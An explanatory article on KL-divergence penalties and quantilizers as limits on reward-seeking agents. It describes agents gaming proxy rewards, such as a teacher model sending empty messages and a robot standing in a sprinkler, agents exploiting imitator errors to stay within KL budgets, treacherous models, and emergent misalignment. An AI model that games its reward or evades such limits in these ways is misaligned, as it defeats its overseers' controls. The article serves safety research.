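KL and chi-squared penalties limit an average over everything an agent might do. A stricter rule limits how much more likely the agent can make any single action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a hypothetical agent that follows such a rule and called it a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution over actions, which might describe how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

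P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Here γ(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. The same factor limits expected harm of any kind. If people following the base distribution cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes it at most once in a thousand, even if a flaw in its goal rewards the disaster. Nobody has to identify the disaster or the flaw beforehand. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

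Anyone who can sample from the base distribution can get the same guarantee with best-of-n, because choosing the best of 1,000 replies makes no reply more than 1,000 times as likely. When good actions are very rare, this takes too many samples to be practical. A comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design that can be built.

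### What the guarantee assumes about the base

The base distribution must be safer than the agent needs to be, by a factor of 1/q. If people cause the disaster once in 500 decisions, then with q = 0.001 the upper bound on the agent's probability of causing it is 2, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The factor also compounds across decisions. An agent that quantilizes six decisions separately, with q = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence of six actions a million times as likely. To keep the factor at 10, it would have to quantilize once over whole plans.

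The limit also applies only to costs, not to benefits that offset them. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a benefit of 10 that the agent's goal leaves out, and the other half have a hidden cost of 10, so people break even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. This would double the expected cost from 5 to 10, the most the guarantee allows, and lose all the benefit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizing offers the best guarantee when the proxy reward can overestimate the true reward but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can underestimate without limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation offers the best guarantee.

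Carey also tested quantilizers that had to learn the base distribution from recordings of people playing three computer games. In one, the proxy reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers got a better true score than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitating the players in the hopping robot game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

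### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trusted person might do, so in practice the reference has to be a model that imitates such people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent that stays close to this model also stays close to the people it imitates.

An agent kept close to an imitation of trusted people may not be close to the people themselves, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. If Ann lives within a mile of Ben and Ben lives within a mile of Carl, Ann can't live more than two miles from Carl. Small KL divergences don't limit one another in this way. Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, while both the imitation and the agent press it 1% of the time. The KL from the people to the imitation is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation predicts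 them very well, and the KL from the agent to the imitation is zero. But the KL from the agent to the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses a button that they never press.

The agent's KL from people is infinite only if they never press the button, but the problem remains if they press it rarely. If they press it once in a million decisions, the agent presses it 10,000 times as often, yet its KL from them is only about 0.08 nats per decision. Quantilizers have the same problem. If the imitation assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a disaster that people would cause one time in a million, the upper bound on the disaster's probability at q = 0.001 rises from 0.001 to 1.

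Such errors add so little to the imitation's training loss that training barely corrects them, as with the image models that scored house numbers as familiar. The image models' errors affected a detector's scores, but an agent can search for errors in the imitation and act on them.

### After an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator remains exploitable in new situations, though more data should make the imitation more accurate. Their imitator starts with Solomonoff's prior over programs, which favours short ones, and updates its weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what trusted people do. An agent then takes over and seeks reward, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over all its future actions.

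The proof concerns an event that has never happened before:

1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The switch makes the program longer by some number of bits, Δ. The second version therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
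3. Both versions have predicted everything equally well so far, so no amount of past data has changed this ratio.
4. Do the same for every program. When the event occurs, the switching programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's KL from the imitator can't exceed Δ bits.

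If Δ is 100, switching to the reward-seeking policy adds at most 100 bits (69 nats) of KL divergence from the imitator, whether the agent then takes a thousand actions or a billion. The agent can also wait for the event before switching, because KL adds up over time and copying the imitator adds none.

Δ covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a small fixed amount of code, and a number that sets how much reward the program looks for. That number depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history, but its description is short because getting within 1% of the maximum reward requires only about 7 bits of precision plus the number's order of magnitude. For a history with a total surprisal of a trillion bits, the order of magnitude takes about 40 more bits and a little overhead.

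The number of trusted actions that the imitator has observed doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps mainly because, as simple events occur, the remaining ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Their proof uses events such as reaching step 10^100, which is easy to describe even though it is far away.

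That proof is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that runs for a trillion steps will never reach step 10^100. The proof matters for such an agent only if a simple new event occurs while it is running. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is good evidence that new events keep happening, but we can't infer from it how many bits they take to describe.

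Cohen and colleagues also assume, separately from the theorem, that high reward is harmful. They argue that a capable agent could secure the maximum reward permanently by taking control of how people set it. They don't think another measure of closeness would do better than KL. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent allowed a distance of 1% could move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the reference were the trusted people themselves and they never took that action. A finite KL from the people would at least prevent the agent from taking actions they never take.

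### A teacher who says nothing

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, a base model then close to the state of the art, played the student and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

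The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty made no difference, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard limit into the network, restricting the teacher to a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these scores in one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget on the first few empty messages. Later ones used little of it, presumably because Mixtral assigns a high probability to more silence after several silent turns. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With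 a budget of 10 nats, it used almost all of the budget on the same plan but carried it out less reliably.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each side.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
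| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned from. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training text, and it is less convincing for the 10-nat teacher than it would be for one that was always silent.

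Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. The teacher with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the teacher with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low, so they advise developers to track the total KL.

The researchers are careful to claim only that the experiment shows an agent can, within a small KL budget, redirect a language model towards a simple behaviour that the people it imitates would rarely show. The theorem relies on policies with nearly the maximum reward being simple because of their high reward. The experiment doesn't show this, since the behaviour the agent learned, silence, is simple regardless of its reward. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event. The experiment used only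 one task and three training runs at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had earned much less reward.

A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier after changes too small for a person to notice. The commenter suggested measuring KL on summaries of the text as well as on its tokens, so that a conversation has to look normal at several scales. A summary like "the teacher ignored the student" might well be improbable enough for this measure to detect the teacher's silence, but someone would have to test this.

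### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit and change the reference. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Most theoretical work on imitation assumes that the learner can start again after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. This imitator has only one life. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. Here is an invented example with two models:

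| | Wait | Send the email | Delete the files | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Limiting the agent's KL from the imitator therefore also limits its KL from the person, which is never larger. This blocks the argument about unprecedented events, because programs that switch to seeking reward can still be among the models but can't raise an action's probability above what the correct model gives it. The agent must also be allowed to stop and ask, because sometimes no action will fit within its KL limit.

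A setting called α determines how many models stay in the set. If the correct model starts with a weight of w, it stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The designer therefore needs to set α well below w, but doesn't know w. A smaller α keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement among them and more questions from the agent.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of her choices. In 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

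The theorem guarantees far less than this. It limits the sum of the cubed probability of asking over all time steps, so questions must eventually become rarer. But the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. For the travel agent, it is about 2 × 10^50 if all models start with equal weight, so the imitator could ask at every step of any realistic lifetime without exceeding it. The guarantee also requires the correct model to be among those considered, which is infeasible in many settings, according to the paper.

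In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy discussed with Cohen how many questions the imitator might need to ask. Christiano worried about treacherous models, which predict a person correctly until a particular moment and then recommend something catastrophic. If many of these outweigh the correct model and each departs from it at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate question to eliminate each one. He wouldn't have been surprised if the correct model took 100 bits more to describe than an effective treacherous one, which would give the treacherous model about 10^30 times as much weight. Cohen replied that a treacherous model must compute the correct prediction and also determine when to depart from it, so the correct model should be shorter. Christiano answered that part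 of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it.

Kosoy sketched a rule under which the imitator compares the total weight behind each action and asks for help when the margin is too small to rule out interference from bad models. Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions the imitator needs to ask when people's choices are deterministic, provided the bad models don't have vastly more weight than the correct one. He still considered the ratio of those weights an open problem.

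Staying close to what people would do also limits what an agent can achieve. A reader of the LessWrong post would reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit, and say they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

### From ideal imitators to trained networks

Nobody can run either of these imitators exactly, so the argument's practical value depends on how much of it applies to neural networks. The part about misplaced probability applies directly, because a language model normally gives every possible token some probability.

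The part about simple behaviour is much less certain. Cohen and colleagues cite the argument of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know how much probability a network gives to reward-seeking after a new event. Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient systems to run one hypothesis most of the time. Such a network needn't reserve a 2^(−Δ) share of probability for every alternative, and might confidently predict that people will carry on as before. But a model trained on text by millions of writers has to allow for many kinds of behaviour, and the case of the silent teacher shows that an agent can exploit this.

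The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists with a small KL divergence from the imitation, but the agent still has to find it. In the conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described current systems as too weak to show this exact failure. That weakness offers less protection as agents get better at finding high-reward strategies.

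The size of the budgets ordinarily used may matter more than the details of the prior. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token has a total budget of 10,000 nats, or about 14,000 bits, after a million tokens. Even if a trained network gave a harmful plan a probability of only 2^(−1000), far less than an ideal imitator might, carrying out the plan would use only about 1,000 of those bits. A budget of 20 nats for the same million tokens would be much safer, but the agent could then do little that the imitator wouldn't.

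An agent can avoid some of this trade-off by asking for help. The obvious way to approximate this is to train several imitators and have the agent ask whenever they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same records can share an error, in which case they agree and the agent doesn't ask for help.

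To test the doubtful part of the argument, researchers could remove every instance of some simple event from an imitator's training data, stage the event, and measure how much probability the imitator assigns to a simple behaviour that people never show. They could then repeat the test with ten times as much data to see whether that probability falls.

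## Divergence averages that miss large changes on some inputs

A developer who reports the KL divergence between two versions of a chatbot has to choose the prompts on which to compare them. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) writes this choice into the definition:

KL(p, q) = E_{x∼p₀} D(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x))

Here p(·|x) and q(·|x) are the two models' distributions over replies to a prompt x, and p₀ is the evaluation distribution over prompts.

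Suppose an update changes a chatbot's replies by 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and by 0 on all the others. The average is 0.005 nats, which looks negligible. But 5 nats is enough for the new model to always do something on those prompts that the old model did about once in 150 replies. If the chatbot answers ten million prompts a day, this would affect ten thousand of them.

A very different update can have the same average divergence. Suppose every prompt has two equally good answers, and the update raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 55%. The divergence is 0.005 nats on every prompt. Total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, averages about 0.001 for the first update and 0.05 for the second.

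*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that this difference matters for compressed models, which developers shrink so that they run more cheaply. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, total variation closely matched how often a copy's most probable next token differed from the original's. KL was less reliable. In 11% of comparisons between copies of different models on different texts, the copy with the lower KL had changed more of its choices, against 1% for total variation. (The comparisons covered pairs whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%.)

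Total variation is the better measure of how many choices changed. It does not help with rare but severe changes, since its value is 50 times smaller for the first chatbot update than for the second.

A large divergence can also be unimportant. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, measured by KL relative to the models' entropies. The search found differences such as one model marking headings with hash signs where the other used bold text, but it did not find more interesting differences in behaviour.

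### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to answer coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. Some of the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to teach a model a narrow bad behaviour without making it generally misaligned. They needed a KL penalty on data from other domains to keep the change narrow. Their explanation is that general misalignment requires smaller changes to the model's parameters and is more stable. When they trained the narrow model a little more without the penalty, the misbehaviour spread.

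In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty as a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They computed the penalty on the customer's training data, with the original model as the safe reference. Their four datasets contained subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 6,000 examples each. They asked the fine-tuned models eight general questions in three formats, and another model judged the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

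The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

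The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment, although nobody had computed the penalty on the general questions. It also removed between a third and two thirds of the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues consider that a drawback, because a defence that blocks narrow changes may also stop customers from teaching a model legitimate new tasks.

The two penalties behave differently because they use different prompts. A penalty on other domains lets the model's medical answers change by any amount, provided that its other answers stay the same. A penalty on the medical training data discourages the change that the customer is paying for. Adjusting the strength of this second penalty didn't solve the problem. At about a third of the strength used in the table, the medical model kept all of its narrow misbehaviour but still gave misaligned answers to 10% of the general questions.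 At three times the strength used in the table, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the narrow rate fell to 7%. The code dataset was easier. The weaker penalty left broad misalignment there at 0.5% and the narrow behaviour almost intact.

The KL penalty's side effects depended on how far the new task was from what the model already did. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply". Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the original model always got wrong. Accuracy on those was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

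Their best defence mixed in ordinary instructions and answers, amounting to 5% of the training data, instead of using a KL penalty. They chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. This cut broad misalignment by an average of 94% and left the narrow behaviour intact. At 5%, it was less effective on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and eight questions are a small sample of what people ask. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as uneven across evaluation questions, so a different set of eight could give a different rate.

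Other work from 2026 suggests the effect is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied the reverse process, in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. This was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

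Tests that use general questions may also miss misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training to misbehave so that it associates the behaviour with the instruction. After each remedy, models could pass standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. The experiments were small and artificial and did not include a KL penalty, but they cast some doubt on mixing in good data, which Kaczér and colleagues evaluated using general questions without such cues.

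### Forgetting old skills

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Some earlier work held that forgetting depends on how much a model's outputs shift on its old tasks. This is hard to use in practice because nobody can list everything a large language model could do before fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that they could predict forgetting from the new task alone. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy answers from an outside source, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. The reinforcement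 learning had no KL penalty.

The models could learn the new tasks through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning weakened their older skills. Shenfeld and colleagues measured those skills in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, and reinforcement learning left the scores almost unchanged.

To look for the cause, they built an experiment small enough to run to completion. They first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits only, this time accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, "0" was as correct as "4".

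Many policies get a perfect score on this task, and some are much closer to the original network than others. Suppose the original network, shown a picture of a 4, assigns 50% probability to "4", 20% to "8", 10% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. A network that drops the odd digits and keeps the others in proportion has a KL of 0.22 nats from the original. One that always answers "0" has a KL of 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards whichever solution the supplied labels specify.

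The KL on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method had trained it. A curve fitted to the results using D(original‖new) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse direction, which the usual RLHF penalty uses, explained 93%. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

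Two further tests support this account. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the lowest possible KL, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned a network on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the network showed about the same amount of forgetting as that model. The outputs the network learned to produce therefore mattered more than the training method.

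Shenfeld and colleagues found that change on the new task is a good guide to change on the old ones, presumably because the same parameters serve both. This is compatible with the older view that shifts on old tasks matter, since a network that can no longer recognise a shoe must have changed its outputs on pictures of shoes. It also fits the result of Kaczér and colleagues, in which a penalty on narrow training data protected the answers to general questions. But a statistical relationship across ordinary training runs doesn't guarantee that a small change on the new task means a small change on the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism and haven't tested the largest models.

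*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than a fine-tuned one, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence. It also preserved more of the internal components that had supported the old task. Ranking the two models by KL divergence would have led to the incorrect prediction that the reinforcement learning model would forget more.

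*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models behaviour as two bell curves, one old and one new. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone minimises D(data‖model), and the best solution gives the old curve no weight. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to minimising the divergence in the other direction, towards a target that includes both curves, and it barely changes the old one. The results differ partly because only the second target includes the old behaviour. Mixing old examples into the fine-tuning data also prevents severe forgetting in this model.

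### Small changes in choices, large changes in states

Averages can also mislead when an agent makes many choices, because each choice affects the situations, or *states*, it meets later. Suppose a device raises or lowers a patient's insulin dose by one small unit at each of 1,000 steps. The reference policy does each half the time, while a trained policy lowers the dose 55% of the time. The KL is 0.005 nats per step, the same as for the chatbot updates. But after 1,000 steps, the trained policy has lowered the dose by 100 units on average. The reference policy ends with a drop that large in fewer than one run in a thousand.

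The total KL over the run is 5 nats, which would have been a clear warning. The total also puts an upper limit on how far the two policies' distributions of final doses can diverge. The average per step gives this limit only if the number of steps is known.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward prioritised lowering the cost of insulin, so the trained policy became slightly more likely to give a little less of it. Its choices stayed close to those of the reference policy, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often the two policies reach each state as well as what they choose there. This divergence can't be calculated directly for a complex environment, so they estimated it with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

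They compared the penalties in three realistic simulators and a toy world. In the traffic simulator, a policy rewarded for average speed blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The pandemic policy set lockdown levels, and its reward left out their political downsides. In the toy world, a robot that waters tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

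| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on states and choices | Chi-squared on states and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Changing the comparison mattered most for glucose, where the usual penalty prevented disaster but did no better than the reference policy. The penalties on states and choices came close to the −43.4 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, the usual penalty worked nearly as well as these. A penalty on states alone worked best for the pandemic policy but did poorly in traffic.

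These are medians of five runs at whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states and choices also worked over a wider range of strengths.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, since an early choice can lead to situations that the reference policy would rarely reach.

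Kwa and colleagues object that KL remains weak against heavy-tailed errors even when it compares states. Their objection applies to the KL penalties in the table but is weaker against the chi-squared penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

A penalty on states also depends on having a good reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested the best of these penalties in the same four environments with reference policies that performed poorly. They got better results by correcting the reward itself, using judgments of whether a run from the trained policy was better than a run from the reference. Their method had an advantage in this comparison, because the judgments came from the true reward, which the penalties did not use. Still, the result suggests that a reference policy too poor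 to imitate can help expose errors in a reward.

### When a small KL is enough

A small average limits how many prompts can have a large divergence, because KL divergence is never negative. If the average is 0.005 nats, at most one prompt in a thousand can have a divergence of 5 nats or more, and at most one in a hundred can have a divergence of 0.5 nats or more. This supports the claim that the model's behaviour has hardly changed on typical prompts from the evaluation distribution.

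The claim can extend to other users if their prompts are similar enough. If no prompt is more than M times as common among them as in the evaluation, their average divergence is at most M times as high, by the same reasoning that limits a quantilizer's expected harm. An average of 0.005 nats in the evaluation limits theirs to 0.05 nats if M is 10, but only to 5 nats if M is 1,000, which rules out very little. The average sets no limit on divergence for prompts that never occur in the evaluation, such as those containing a cue that the evaluators didn't think of.

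Developers also have to estimate the average from a sample. If one prompt in a thousand has changed, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of the changed prompts 37% of the time, and the measured KL will be zero. Developers would have to sample about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one changed prompt.

Separate averages for different kinds of prompts are more informative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method for training safer reasoning models, reports a high KL from the original model on safety prompts, sustained throughout the reply, and a low KL on general prompts. This is a desirable pattern for safety training, and a single average over both sets would have hidden it. The low KL is reasonable evidence that the model answers similar general prompts much as it did before. Someone still has to read the safety answers to find out whether they improved, because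 the high KL shows only that they changed.

It is better to estimate the frequency of rare and severe behaviour directly than to infer it from a divergence. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this by concentrating its search on prompts that produce increasingly severe replies. The method still needs a distribution over prompts, which it builds by converting random numbers into text using another language model's vocabulary. Choosing a different language model for this step exposes different risks. Keeping the choice fixed lets researchers compare chatbots fairly, but they should also test a chatbot that looks safe under one distribution of prompts under others.
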